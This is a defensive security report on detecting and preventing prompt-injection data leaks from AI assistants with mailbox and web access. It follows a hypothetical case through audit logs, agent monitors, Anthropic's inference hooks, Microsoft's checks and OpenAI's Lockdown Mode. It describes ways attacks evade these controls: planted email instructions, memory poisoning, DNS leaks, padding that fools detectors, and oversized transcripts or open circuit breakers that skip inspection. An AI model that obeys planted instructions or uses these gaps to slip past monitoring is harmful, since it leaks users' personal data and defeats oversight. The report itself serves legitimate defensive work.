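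In some of the more expensive Google editions, the OAuth log also records each call an outside app makes. An entry includes the app, the user, the method called and the size of the response, but Google lists no field for the message. An analyst could see that ChatGPT had fetched something from Tom's mailbox 40 times that morning and how many bytes came back, but not which emails it had read.

The Gmail log might fill that gap, because its schema includes the event "An application accessed a message on behalf of a user". However, Google mentioned only Gemini when it announced this kind of logging in September 2025, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT or Claude also triggers the event. A company can find out by asking its assistant to read one known email and then checking the log. It can test Drive's log the same way.

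Microsoft documents access by outside apps more clearly. Its mail service, Exchange Online, records an audit event called MailItemsAccessed for every mail protocol, including REST, the interface type cloud services normally use. According to Microsoft, the event is on by default for users with an E3 or E5 licence. When an app opens individual messages, the record includes each message's Internet message ID, a unique identifier in the email's header. It also includes the user, the client's IP address and a session ID.

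Microsoft combines all the messages opened within two minutes into one record. It also drops repeat readings of the same message within an hour, unless a detail such as the IP address or session has changed. The log is therefore better evidence of which messages an app opened than of how often it opened them. Older archives may also have gaps. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* describes a limit of 1,000 records per mailbox in 24 hours, after which Exchange stopped logging these events for a day. The current version does not mention the limit.

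Sign-in records are less useful here than they would be if someone had stolen Tom's password. OpenAI uses the token that Tom approved, so it does not have to sign in as him for each task. Google also notes that its sign-in log does not show which system someone used to sign in. The team can still use these records to check the simpler explanation that a thief logged in to Tom's account.

### From the email to the attacker's server

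Suppose the company's mail is in Microsoft 365 and every record still exists. The analyst can work through them in this order:

1. **Suspicious message.** A search finds an email in Tom's inbox that arrived at 8:52 and links to an unfamiliar domain. The analyst copies its message ID.
2. **Assistant session.** The analyst searches the MailItemsAccessed records for that ID and finds one from 9:15, with Tom as the user and an IP address that OpenAI publishes as its own. OpenAI's export shows that Tom had a conversation with ChatGPT at that time.
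3. **Records read.** The 9:15 record and others from the same session list the other messages ChatGPT opened. Marta's is among them.
4. **Web activity.** OpenAI's conversation record lists the browser among the tools ChatGPT used.
5. **Destination.** The analyst looks for the full address of each page ChatGPT requested, which would show whether Marta's details went to the attacker.

The second step is weaker because Microsoft's record has no field for a ChatGPT conversation, so the analyst has to match the record to a conversation by user and time. If Tom had three conversations open at 9:15, ChatGPT could have read the email in any of them. The analyst can identify the right one if OpenAI's app log contains the text that the mail service returned.

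The third step establishes the most that could have leaked from Tom's mailbox. If ChatGPT opened 40 emails in that session, the attacker could have received the contents of those 40 but not of the thousands it did not open. ChatGPT might also have had access to files or memories, which the team would have to check separately.

The leak's destination is the detail most likely to be missing, because the full address of an uncited page may exist only in OpenAI's internal systems and in the attacker's log. OpenAI mentions data that it logs internally for audit or security, and the affected company could ask OpenAI to search it. OpenAI's documentation does not explain what that data includes or how long OpenAI keeps it.

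Even without knowing the destination, investigators can use the records to clear many employees. Suppose 400 people received the planted email, 30 of them had connected ChatGPT to their mail, and ChatGPT opened the email for six. The team can then concentrate on six conversations. Microsoft designed MailItemsAccessed to help companies show that nobody had accessed a particular email. However, Google's *Data retention and lag times* warns that its logs may occasionally omit an event, so this method could wrongly clear someone.

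For those six, the team knows that ChatGPT read the instructions but not whether it followed them. Microsoft advises investigators to assume that data was accessed when they cannot be certain, which fits laws that require a company to report a breach unless it can prove there was none. Repeating Tom's request would prove little, even if OpenAI had not fixed the flaw, because identical inputs can leave different traces. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the personal assistant OpenClaw, makes this point, and Radware saw the same inconsistency while developing ShadowLeak.

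### Why heavy mailbox reading looks normal

Methods for investigating mailboxes mostly assume an outsider has broken in. NVISO's *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025) works through a mock case in which a company's customers receive fraudulent emails asking them to change bank details. In such a case, Microsoft tells the analyst to separate the intruder's reads from the owner's by comparing IP addresses, mail protocols and session IDs.

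That comparison does not work in Tom's case, because ChatGPT read both the planted email and Marta's email through the same connector, from OpenAI's addresses, during a task Tom had started. The reads that served the attacker have the same origin as those that served Tom, and some reads served both.

The number of emails the agent opened is little help either. In its ShadowLeak test, Radware asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee. An assistant that does this properly opens many emails whether or not one contains an attack. The leak might need only one extra web request.

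Elastic's *Suspicious Microsoft 365 Mail Access by ClientAppId* describes a detection rule that raises an alert when an app whose identifier first appeared within the last ten days reads a mailbox. The rule could catch a malicious app that an employee had just approved, but it would not flag a ChatGPT connector in use since the spring.

One of Radware's attacks should leave a more distinctive pattern. In the version of ZombieAgent that planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, ChatGPT opened the attacker's email every time the user sent a message. The mail log might therefore show an app opening the same old email day after day, even when the user had asked about something else. Microsoft's filter would hide some repeats within each hour but not the pattern over a week. A search for emails that an assistant has opened on many days would be easy to run, though it would also turn up a few innocent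 ones, such as a list of current projects.

### How far back the records go

The 81 days start from Radware's first report. The flaw must have existed before then, so the exposure probably lasted longer.

On 8 January, OpenAI's 30-day window would have covered about 7 of the 81 days, or 9%. Tom's 12 November conversation would have been gone for almost four weeks. When Radware published ShadowLeak, the same window would have reached back only to 19 August, which was after OpenAI's fix, so it would have covered none of the exposure.

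These figures are illustrative, because OpenAI's current conversation logs date only from March 2026. They show what would happen if a similar flaw were discovered today on a similar schedule.

The table applies current retention periods to both cases, for a team that starts work on the day of publication.

| Record | Kept for | ZombieAgent: days covered out of 81 | ShadowLeak: exposure covered |
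|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI compliance logs | 30 days | About 7 | None |
| Google email log search | 30 days | About 7 | None |
| Google's Gmail, Drive, OAuth and sign-in logs | 6 months | 81 | All from the first report |
| Microsoft 365 audit records, standard period | 180 days | 81 | All from the first report |

The mail service's records outlast OpenAI's by about five months. In January, Tom's company could probably have shown that ChatGPT read both emails but could no longer have retrieved the conversation in which it did so. By late March 2026, Google and Microsoft would also have started deleting their logs from the earliest days of the ZombieAgent exposure.

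Keeping logs longer helps only if the relevant type of event was already being logged when the leak happened. Google introduced the Gmail event for reads by an application after ShadowLeak became public, so a six-month log would contain no such events from the ShadowLeak period, even if outside assistants do trigger it.

Companies can avoid most of this loss by continuously exporting logs to their own storage. Google does not let administrators lengthen its retention periods, but they can forward log events to Google Cloud and set their own limits there. Microsoft lists columns for Google activity records collected in Sentinel, its SIEM, that include the name of the application that acted and whether it was impersonating a user.

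The export has to be running before the leak, which is why Anthropic recommends setting up its compliance records before employees get access to Claude. Google's BigQuery export is a small exception, because a company that turns it on also receives six months of past records of people viewing messages.

### A hundred false alarms a day

With a complete archive, the team could use a rule to search for the leak instead of starting from a suspicious email. Suppose employees at a large company start 10,000 agent runs a day, and the rule wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That gives about 100 false alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 25 hours a day, or about three full-time analysts. Over all 81 days of the ZombieAgent exposure, the rule would produce about 8,100 false alerts and perhaps one real one, and reviewing them would take one analyst roughly a year.

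A 1% error rate may be optimistic. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested several detectors, most of them built for the study, on records of agents' tool calls after the sessions had finished. One detector scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one 88% of the time, but it also wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless sessions. If attackers had hijacked 20 of 1,000 sessions, it would have raised about 203 alerts, only 15 of them real. If they had hijacked one session in 1,000, only one alert in 250 would have been real.

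Even at that lower rate, the company with 10,000 runs a day would have ten hijacked runs daily, which is probably far more than actually occur. The rarer real attacks are, the more likely it is that an alert is a false alarm.

The detectors also failed on unfamiliar data. Abbasi and colleagues trained them on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with recorded runs. None did better than chance. Two of them had raised almost no false alerts on AgentDrift, apparently because they had learned to recognise how that collection was written. An attacker might also fool the detectors fairly easily. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text cut the share of attacks that one detector caught from 77% to 3%, though the researchers did not check whether the padded instructions would still have worked on an agent.

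AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, was less affected by the change of benchmark. It asks a language model whether each action serves the user's original request, which is close to what an investigator would ask about Tom's session. On AgentDojo it ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 93% of the time. With an open model from Meta, its own decision rule would still have given about nine false alerts for each true one at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it would have given about two false alerts for each true one on AgentDojo, but more than 17 on AgentDrift. A company would have to test it on its own agents before relying on either number.

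### What the detectors need to read

AlignmentCheck reads the user's request and the details of each action, including the address of any page the agent opens. Anthropic's Cowork transcripts contain both. ChatGPT's conversation records would show AlignmentCheck that ChatGPT had used a browser, but probably not which uncited pages it had opened.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared attack detection with and without the content of tool calls. With only tool names, response lengths and a hash of the inputs, a detector ranked an attacked session above a harmless one 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With the inputs and responses themselves, the figure rose to 92%. This suggests that a log listing only which tools ran is a poor basis for detection. Even with content, the detector in one test run caught only 37% of the attacks that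 altered just a tool's input, against 87% of those that altered both the input and the response.

*TraceAegis* (2025) assumes that a company often cannot obtain an agent's prompts or reasoning, so its detector needs only the order, inputs and outputs of tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can collect. That would suit companies that run their own agents, but when ChatGPT browses from OpenAI's servers, the gateway would have to sit inside OpenAI's network.

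*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes Origin, a tool that traces malicious content back to the line of code through which it entered an application. Origin found the right line in all eight incidents studied, across five applications. Developers often leave the relevant function calls out of their logs to save computing time or protect privacy, so without Origin, an analyst investigating one of the applications would have had to inspect 1,518 candidate calls by hand.

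Tom's company could not use Origin on ChatGPT, because the tool needs the application's source code and Cai and colleagues exclude agents in which the model decides what to do next. OpenAI might be able to build something similar for itself, but it would address a different problem. Tom's company already knows that the attack entered by email and wants to know what went out.

### Letting an AI model read the logs

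A security team with thousands of log entries to review may well hand them to an AI model. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that when models correctly identified an attack in system logs, they usually explained it accurately. They also flagged a lot of harmless activity, especially when it involved unusual names or high volumes. An assistant reading 200 emails for a legitimate report could therefore be flagged, while a single request that leaks data to an ordinary-looking domain might be missed.

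Missing links between records cause a subtler problem. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two models the saved records of agents doing simulated banking tasks. In one case, an agent paid a bill and noted that it had relied on a source labelled "in-3". The records included the bill, with the right account number, but the researchers had removed the table that showed which document "in-3" was. The correct answer was that the evidence did not settle whether the agent had relied on that bill.

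Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases that depended on the missing table, and guessed correctly in 22. An OpenAI model named a source in 21 cases and was right in 12. With the table restored, Claude gave a properly supported answer in 24 of the 28. A simple program that matched labels to records handled every case correctly, including those where it had to report that the source could not be determined.

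An investigator in Tom's case faces much the same temptation. The planted email, the two reads and the use of a browser all suggest that Marta's address went to the attacker. A model writing up the incident might state this as fact when it is only a guess, though one that could easily be right.

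## Checks a customer can run before an agent acts

Logs can help Tom's company find a leak, but only after Marta's address has been sent. To stop the request, something has to inspect it in the provider's cloud before the provider's computer sends it. For example, the provider can pause the agent, send a server chosen by the customer a description of what the agent is about to read or do, and wait for permission. Anthropic launched a feature of this kind, inference hooks, on 5 August 2026. Microsoft has a narrower one for agents that companies build in Copilot Studio.

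### How inference hooks work

Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a check that, when turned on, runs before inference, the step in which a model processes text and produces an answer. When Tom submits a prompt, Anthropic's servers hold it while they send the conversation so far to the company's "AI security server", which examines the text and returns "allow" or "deny". Claude starts work only if the request is allowed. After a denial, the model never receives the request, and Tom sees a message that can include the server's reason.

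The company can write this server itself or use a security vendor's. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Inference hooks* (2026), names Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler. Anthropic signs its requests so that the server can reject forged ones. The exchange must finish within a time limit the company sets, which is 5 seconds by default and 10 at most. Anthropic records each denial in the Activity Feed, along with any reference number the server supplied. The company needs its own copy of the blocked text if it wants to see it.

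The check runs at Anthropic, so it works the same way on Tom's laptop and his phone, and his company doesn't have to install anything on either. But the prompt has already left the company by the time it is checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* reported that when the server blocks a prompt, "The data stays inside the enterprise perimeter." That is wrong, because Anthropic already has the message by then. The block only keeps the message from the model, and on claude.ai the blocked message stays in the conversation.

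### Which check comes in time

At launch, Anthropic asked the customer's server for a verdict only before running the model. This still covers tool results, because the model has to run again to process each one, and Anthropic first sends the updated conversation for another verdict. The customer's server therefore receives a poisoned email or web page before Claude does, as Levi (2026) points out in *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks*, a security vendor's review of the documentation.

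The table follows Tom's task through the current version, which also checks tool calls.

| Moment | What the company's server receives | What a denial would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tom sends his prompt | The prompt | Stop a harmless task |
| Claude calls the mail search | The search terms | Stop the mailbox read |
| The mail service replies | The conversation, with Marta's email and the attacker's | Keep the planted instructions from Claude |
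| Claude calls the web fetch tool | The address, with Marta's details in it | Stop the leak |
| The page comes back | The conversation, with the address and the page | Stop the task after the leak |

The server has a good chance to stop the attack when the mail arrives. It receives the tool's output as text, so it should be able to read white letters on a white background as easily as any others. But it still has to recognise the email as an attack, and Radware's successful email had an official-sounding pretext that might well pass for an ordinary HR message. If the server allowed the email, the next check in the August version of the feature came only after the page had returned, when the attacker's log already had Marta's address.

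Anthropic has since added a setting called "Validate tool calls", which fills in the second and fourth rows. When Claude's response contains tool calls, Anthropic sends them to the customer's server and waits for a verdict before running any. According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, the setting is on by default in a new configuration. A company that set up its hooks in August should check whether the setting is on.

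The server gives one verdict for all the tool calls in a response, so if Claude calls tools to search the calendar and open the attacker's page, the server has to allow both or deny both. A denial also ends the response, but anything already on Tom's screen stays there.

The check on a tool call includes only Claude's latest message, so the server would receive a web address containing "8-harbour-row" without the email that text came from. To connect the two, the server has to store the earlier conversation and match it by session identifier, which Anthropic doesn't always supply. If Claude encoded the details first, the server would also have to decode them.

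A cruder rule that denies any web fetch in a session that has already read someone's mail would avoid most of this work. It would stop ShadowLeak however the attacker disguised the data, as well as an attack that spells out a word through a series of harmless pages. However, it would also prevent the agent from doing what Tom asked, which was to read his mail and check the details online.

### Claude's own web tools

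Tool-call validation covers Anthropic's web search. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* sorts tools by who runs them, and gives web search and code execution as examples of "platform" tools, which Anthropic's API runs. Claude.ai has its own web search tool, in a separate category. In Anthropic's example of a call to that tool, the query mentions an unannounced $4.2 billion acquisition. A company would want to block that search even if no attacker were involved.

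The documentation doesn't name the web fetch tool, but its calls are probably sent to the security server. The tool fits the definition of a platform tool because Anthropic's servers run it, and it isn't among the tools whose calls Anthropic says it may leave out, such as those that end a chat, switch to a larger model or read the user's saved memory. That list only gives examples, though, so it may be incomplete. A customer can check by having the agent fetch a page on the customer's own website. The security server should receive the address before the website logs the visit.

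It is less clear whether the server receives a fetched page before Claude reads it. The launch announcement says that every tool response is checked before the model reads it. The technical documentation describes one check per request, before inference starts, and says the API runs platform tools while it serves a request. If so, Claude might read a fetched page, and any instructions planted in it, before the next check. A customer could settle this too by having Claude fetch a page containing a harmless test phrase that the server is set to deny.

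Rules that depend on a tool's name are unreliable. Claude.ai doesn't always call its search tool "web_search", so a rule that looks for that name could miss some searches. A tool's category shows who runs the tool, not what it can reach, so it doesn't measure risk.

Ayush Paul's attack on Claude shows how much these checks could still miss. Claude took the user's details from memory, and Anthropic may not send memory reads for checking. The customer's server would then see those details only in the next check on the full conversation. The rule against opening web pages after reading mail would not have applied, because Claude hadn't read any mail. The server could have checked each page request, but each address would have looked harmless on its own.

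The checks also only partly cover code. The server should receive a script before Claude runs it, and Anthropic sends a separate check for any tool the script calls. A DNS lookup inside the script is not a tool call and gets no separate check, so the server would have to find a leak like the one Check Point demonstrated in ChatGPT in the script itself.

A company that doesn't want to block anything can have its server allow every request and keep a copy, which could fill some gaps in Anthropic's exports. The exported transcript of a local Cowork session omits any response the user cancelled, but the company's server would already have received any tool call that ran. The hooks also cover Claude Code on the web, whose cloud sessions have no exported transcript.

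### What the checks leave out

The server can't edit anything, so if one paragraph of a long attachment breaks a rule, the server has to block the whole request or let all of it through. For someone like Tom, whose job mostly involves names and home addresses, a strict rule about personal data would make the assistant close to useless.

A denial can also last longer than intended. Every later message includes the denied text again, so the server will probably deny those messages too until the user edits the offending one or starts a new chat. A new chat would not help Tom much, because the attacker's email would still be in his inbox and the next "summarise today's mail" would fetch it again. An attacker who couldn't steal anything could still disable someone's assistant by sending an email that the filter is sure to reject.

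Anthropic sends text extracted from files for inspection, but never sends images. A screenshot containing instructions or a photograph of a confidential document would therefore reach Claude without being checked.

Nothing checks Claude's final answer before the user sees it, so the hooks won't stop an image in the answer from causing a client-side leak.

Only Claude Enterprise customers can use the hooks, which do not cover companies that reach Claude through Anthropic's developer API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. The hooks also do not check some features that Anthropic runs for Enterprise customers, including hosted security scans of a company's code and automatic reviews of proposed changes on GitHub. In voice mode, a small share of tool calls goes unchecked.

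Administrators can also create gaps by exempting people with certain roles, or by inspecting only a percentage of requests while they introduce the feature. If they inspect 50% of requests, a leak that takes a single turn of conversation has an even chance of going uninspected, even if the company has chosen to block requests when its server fails. If the company inspects only selected roles, the hooks don't inspect conversations with Claude in Slack.

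### When the server does not answer

The company chooses in advance whether Anthropic should block a request or let it through unchecked when the security server is slow or offline. The default is to let it through. Blocking is safer, but it means nobody at the company can use Claude while the server is down.

After repeated failures, a circuit breaker, as Anthropic calls it, stops further contact with the server. Under the default setting, every request then goes ahead without inspection. Anthropic waits ten minutes before testing whether the server has recovered, so requests go uninspected for at least that long unless an administrator acts sooner. If an administrator changes any hook setting in the meantime, the automatic tests stop, and someone has to turn enforcement back on by hand.

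The Activity Feed shows when the breaker tripped if the company has turned on the Compliance API. It doesn't list the requests that went through afterwards or record an automatic recovery. An investigator could see when the gap began but would need the server's own logs to find when it ended.

A configuration mistake can have the same effect for a single conversation. Anthropic sends transcripts in full, and they can reach about 10 MB. The widely used web server nginx refuses anything over 1 MB by default, and Anthropic treats the refusal as a failure. As Levi notes, the longest conversations, with the largest attachments, would then go uninspected. An attacker might be able to exploit this by padding an email or its attachment, if the assistant reads all of it.

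### Microsoft's check on Copilot Studio agents

Copilot Studio had a check on outgoing actions before Claude did. Before an agent uses a tool, it can send the proposed call to an outside threat detection service, which allows or blocks it. The service can be the company's own, another vendor's or Microsoft Defender. When Defender blocks a call, it also tells the user and alerts the security team, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (November 2025).

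Microsoft says the service receives the user's recent prompt, the latest chat history, the outputs of earlier tools, and the proposed tool with its inputs. It also receives the agent's explanation for choosing that tool, whereas Anthropic withholds Claude's hidden reasoning. For a case like Tom's, this information is more useful than what Anthropic's check on a tool call receives, because it could include both Marta's email and the outgoing address.

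An example in Microsoft's developer reference shows why the inputs matter. A user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent finds the right address but also adds an outsider in the BCC field. Nothing in the user's request looks wrong, but the sample service blocks the email because of the BCC recipient.

Microsoft gives the checking service one second to answer, compared with Anthropic's default of five. One second is enough to check a list of forbidden domains but tight for a detector that uses a language model. If the service doesn't answer in time, the agent proceeds, according to both the developer reference and a note in Microsoft's setup instructions. However, the same setup page offers a "Block the query" option for late replies and errors. A company that depends on blocking should test it with a server set to answer late.

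Microsoft's check applies only to agents that companies build themselves and in which the model decides which tools to use. It would not help if Tom used Researcher.

Levi wrote in August that no other leading provider let a customer's server inspect tool results before the model read them. That may be right, but Microsoft's customers could already block outgoing tool calls. Anthropic's customers could block them only in Claude Code, where a hook on the employee's machine can stop a tool before it runs.

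### OpenAI

OpenAI does not seem to offer ChatGPT Enterprise customers anything comparable, and Levi found no such control in August. Enkrypt AI, an official OpenAI compliance partner, has filters that can block a prompt or response when they sit inside an application the customer controls. But for ChatGPT Enterprise, it monitors the workspace through OpenAI's Compliance API, which supplies records after the fact.

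OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. Users can give dots custom rules, and there is "a separate check before dots act", which OpenAI apparently operates. Such a check could run in time to stop a leak, but a company that wants its own security server to make the decision would still have no way to connect that server.

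### The price of asking first

Every check makes the user wait. Tom's short task needs five checks. A research task with 100 tool calls, made one at a time, could need 201, because there is one check before each of the model's 101 runs and one for each tool call. Those 201 checks would add about 40 seconds if the server answers each in a fifth of a second, or nearly seven minutes if it takes two seconds. Shadow mode, in which the server's verdicts have no effect, doesn't remove all of the delay, because Anthropic still waits for a verdict on tool calls.

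The data volume grows even faster because each check before inference includes the whole conversation. If each of those 100 steps adds 20 kB of text, the final conversation is about 2 MB, but the server will have received roughly 100 MB in total.

When a security vendor runs the server, all of that text goes to another company. Tom's employer would send Marta's address to the vendor several times in a few minutes to keep it from an attacker. Anthropic's hook system doesn't keep a copy of the text, but the vendor might. Runlayer's *Anthropic Inference hooks* explains that transcripts can appear in Runlayer's product when a customer turns on session scanning. Microsoft warns that an outside service may process customers' data in another region under different policies. A company can avoid this by running its own server, if it has people who can write and maintain one.

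Anthropic's hooks and Microsoft's interface send text to a checking tool that the customer connects, then carry out its verdict. They don't detect attacks themselves, so the quality of the verdict depends on that tool. MintMCP, for example, inspects the newest message about to reach the model, including tool results. It could catch the attacker's email when it arrives, but an attack spread over several innocent-looking messages would be harder to detect.

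False alarms are also more disruptive here than in a review of old logs, because they interrupt people's work. If a detector wrongly denied one check in 1,000 and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful denial over the 201 checks of the long research task would be about 18%. Employees would complain, and the security team would probably loosen the rules. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested had much higher error rates, though they were judging whole sessions rather than single checks.

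There seems to be no published independent test of whether either provider's check stops a real leak. Levi read the documentation but did not test the product. The launch announcement quotes a satisfied customer, the communications company Bandwidth, without any figures. Anthropic's *Release notes* list inference hooks among Enterprise security features announced on 5 November, several of them in beta, so companies have had little time to gather results.

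A company could test its rules by sending a test account an email like Radware's, using invented personal data and a domain the company owns, and repeating the attempt with different wording and encodings. The domain's log would show how many requests got out. Running the same rules in shadow mode on a week of ordinary work would show how many legitimate tasks they would have stopped.

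## Restricting live browsing or routing it through the customer's network

Inference hooks check a request before the provider sends it. A company can also stop the assistant from contacting outside sites, so that planted instructions can't make it send Marta's address to one. Or the company can have a computer on its own network make the requests, so that its firewall and gateway can log and block them.

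### Switching web access off

Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise can turn web search off for a whole workspace or for particular roles. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, a role that denies search overrides any other role that grants it. An administrator could therefore block search for everyone in HR by putting them in one restricted group, even if some also belong to groups that allow it. Turning search off may also remove ChatGPT agent and deep research, which depend on it. This setting doesn't cover custom versions of ChatGPT built outside the workspace, like the fake doctor in Check Point's demonstration, so the administrator has to restrict those separately.

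Agent mode has its own switch, which is off by default for Enterprise customers. A company that turns it on can ask OpenAI to block particular domains, with or without their subdomains. Blocking known domains won't stop an attacker who registers a new one. It is also hard for the company to check that the blocking works, because OpenAI includes the agent's conversations in the compliance logs but not its individual actions.

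On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, nobody can search the web until an owner turns on web search. Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* describes web fetch as part of the same feature, so turning search off should remove both. A company should still test this, since Rovo could still open pages when Atlassian's equivalent switch was off.

Removing a web tool does not necessarily block an agent's network access. An administrator can forbid the web fetch tool in Claude Code, but Anthropic warns that Claude can still use download commands such as curl to reach any address when it runs outside the sandbox.

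A less drastic option is to keep mail access and browsing apart, since ShadowLeak's method of leaking data required an assistant that could do both. Microsoft separates them by default when Researcher operates a computer. ChatGPT's role permissions apply to a person rather than a conversation, so an administrator can't use them to give the same user mail access in one chat and live web access in the next.

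### Allowing only listed sites

A domain allowlist lets the assistant browse only named sites. Developers can restrict OpenAI's web search tool to a list of up to 100 domains, and Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes lists of allowed or blocked domains for search and fetch. For agents that use a browser on the employee's device, Anthropic applies a single list to both its Chrome extension and the browser built into its desktop app.

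Attackers can get around such a list through redirects or shared hosts. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at an approved address can end at the attacker's. OpenAI gives this as a reason for checking exact addresses instead of relying on trusted domains. If the list includes a shared host, such as a cloud storage service, an attacker can open an account there and collect the data from it, much as the AgentFlayer researchers did.

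The list may also restrict less than its name suggests. In the version of Claude Desktop where the employer chooses the model provider, programming sessions treat listed hosts as pre-approved, but Anthropic states that the list doesn't block web fetches to other hosts. By default, new sessions don't ask the user before fetching from those other hosts.

When OpenAI's own address check finds a risk, OpenAI can show the user the information that ChatGPT would send and ask for confirmation, according to *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. Tom would probably refuse if he saw that "8 Harbour Row" was about to be sent to an unknown site, but he might not recognise it if it were encoded.

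### Stored pages and Lockdown Mode

An assistant can also read copies of web pages that its provider collected earlier. The original site receives no request, so the attacker has nothing to log.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached content, "so no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network", according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. OpenAI announced the mode in February 2026 and began offering it to personal and self-serve Business accounts in June. That month, Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Help* that it "looks really good to me".

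As of early December 2026, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the feature as available to eligible personal accounts, self-serve Business accounts and supported managed workspaces. Individuals turn it on in their security settings. In a managed workspace, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it.

If Tom had this role, the attacker's email would still reach the model, which might still follow its instructions. But when the model tried to open an address containing Marta's details, it would find no stored copy, and the attacker's server would receive nothing. The mode should also stop leaks in which the model spells out a word by visiting harmless pages in order, because reading stored copies would not contact the attacker's site.

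Lockdown Mode also disables deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and blocks network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor. ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers, which should close the best-known route for client-side leaks.

Several routes remain open:

- **Connected apps.** In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn apps off. A search sent to an untrusted app could carry Marta's address to whoever runs it, and an app with permission to write could put the address somewhere an attacker can read it. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid both.
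- **Codex.** Its network access does not change.
- **Routes nobody has found yet.** OpenAI says it cannot guarantee that no data will leak. Check Point's DNS attack, for example, did not use the browsing tool.
- **The user.** On personal and self-serve Business accounts, someone who finds the restrictions annoying can turn them off for a single chat.

Lockdown Mode prevents the request to the attacker rather than making it visible, so the company gains no new records. An administrator could test the mode by publishing a new page on the company's website, asking the agent to open it from a locked-down account, and checking that the website's log shows no visit from OpenAI.

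Companies that want ChatGPT to search stored pages without the other restrictions may be able to get OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. Some regulated workspaces have it by default, and OpenAI can configure it for other eligible ones. It changes only how ChatGPT searches the web, so companies would need to check separately whether agent mode can still open live sites. Developers have a similar "cached" setting for OpenAI's search tool.

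The main drawback is that stored pages may be out of date. OpenAI does not promise to refresh a page by any particular time, and can't always tell the user when it stored a copy. New pages, pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers may be missing. Tom could probably confirm that Harbour Row exists, but not that a professional register suspended someone this morning.

### Sending an agent's browser through the company's proxy

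A company that needs live pages can route the requests through a point it can monitor. AWS hosts Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser for agents that its customers build. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports proxy configuration* (2026) announced that customers could send the browser's traffic through their own proxy for auditing and policy enforcement. The following month, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds support for Chrome policies and custom root CA* (2026) announced support for customers' own certificates, which lets the browser work with a proxy that inspects TLS traffic.

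With both features on, the company can see the fourth hop in Tom's case, the request to the attacker. Its proxy can log the full address, including Marta's details, and block the request. This also handles redirects better than checking only the first address, because the browser has to make a new request for each redirect and the proxy can check every one.

The proxy logs only the traffic that the customer routes through it. AWS's *ProxyConfiguration* allows up to five proxies, each handling different domains, plus a list of domains that the browser contacts directly. If someone adds a busy cloud storage service to that list to speed up browsing, an attacker could use that service without leaving a trace in the proxy's log.

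These settings also cover only the browser. An agent may run code in a separate AgentCore tool, where BeyondTrust found the DNS gap that AWS has since closed. Customers can connect AgentCore's tools to their own private cloud network and use its firewall rules to limit what the tools can reach. According to AWS, agents with the same network settings share network interfaces, so an address in a firewall log may not identify the agent that sent a request. Giving the HR agent its own network settings would make an investigation easier.

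Tom's company would have to build and maintain this agent, whereas ChatGPT works as soon as he signs in. The company would also have to avoid search tools that bypass the proxy. For example, Microsoft offers developers on its Azure cloud a ready-made web search tool that sends data to Bing.

### Running Claude's tools on company machines

Anthropic normally runs Claude Code cloud sessions on its own servers. Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* describes a public beta that lets Team and Enterprise customers run these sessions on their own machines. A program called a runner takes a session from Anthropic's queue and starts Claude Code inside the customer's network.

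Requests that Claude Code makes from the runner, such as page fetches and download commands, then leave through the company's network and can go through its proxy. Anthropic's compliance exports omit Claude Code's cloud sessions, so the proxy log may be the company's only record of the sites such a session contacted.

Anthropic can't enforce the restriction for the customer. Its deployment guide tells companies to block all outgoing traffic from runners except to approved hosts, because Claude can run commands that try to reach any address. Companies that set a proxy in the runner's configuration also need the firewall to block direct connections, because a program can ignore the proxy setting.

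Some traffic still bypasses the company's tools. Claude Code's web search runs on Anthropic's servers, and customers can't redirect it, though they can forbid it and connect their own search tool. Connectors also reach these sessions through Anthropic, so the company's firewall would not detect Claude reading a cloud mailbox. The conversation, including the results of tool calls, also goes to Anthropic.

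Self-hosting also exposes the company to new risks. Anyone in its Claude organisation can start a session on any of its runners, and the session can execute code there. Anthropic recommends a fresh container for each session, with no passwords or keys that grant broad access. In *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, Anthropic "strongly" recommends its hosted service for most enterprises and tells the rest to assign engineers to setup and maintenance. Customers with zero data retention can't use the self-hosted version.

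Companies that build other kinds of agents can use Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for restricting network access, isolating tools from one another and keeping logs. Anthropic says the customer's worker runs each tool call, but its guide doesn't specify whether that includes the built-in web search and web fetch tools. A company could find out by having the agent fetch a page from the company's own website and checking which IP address the request came from.

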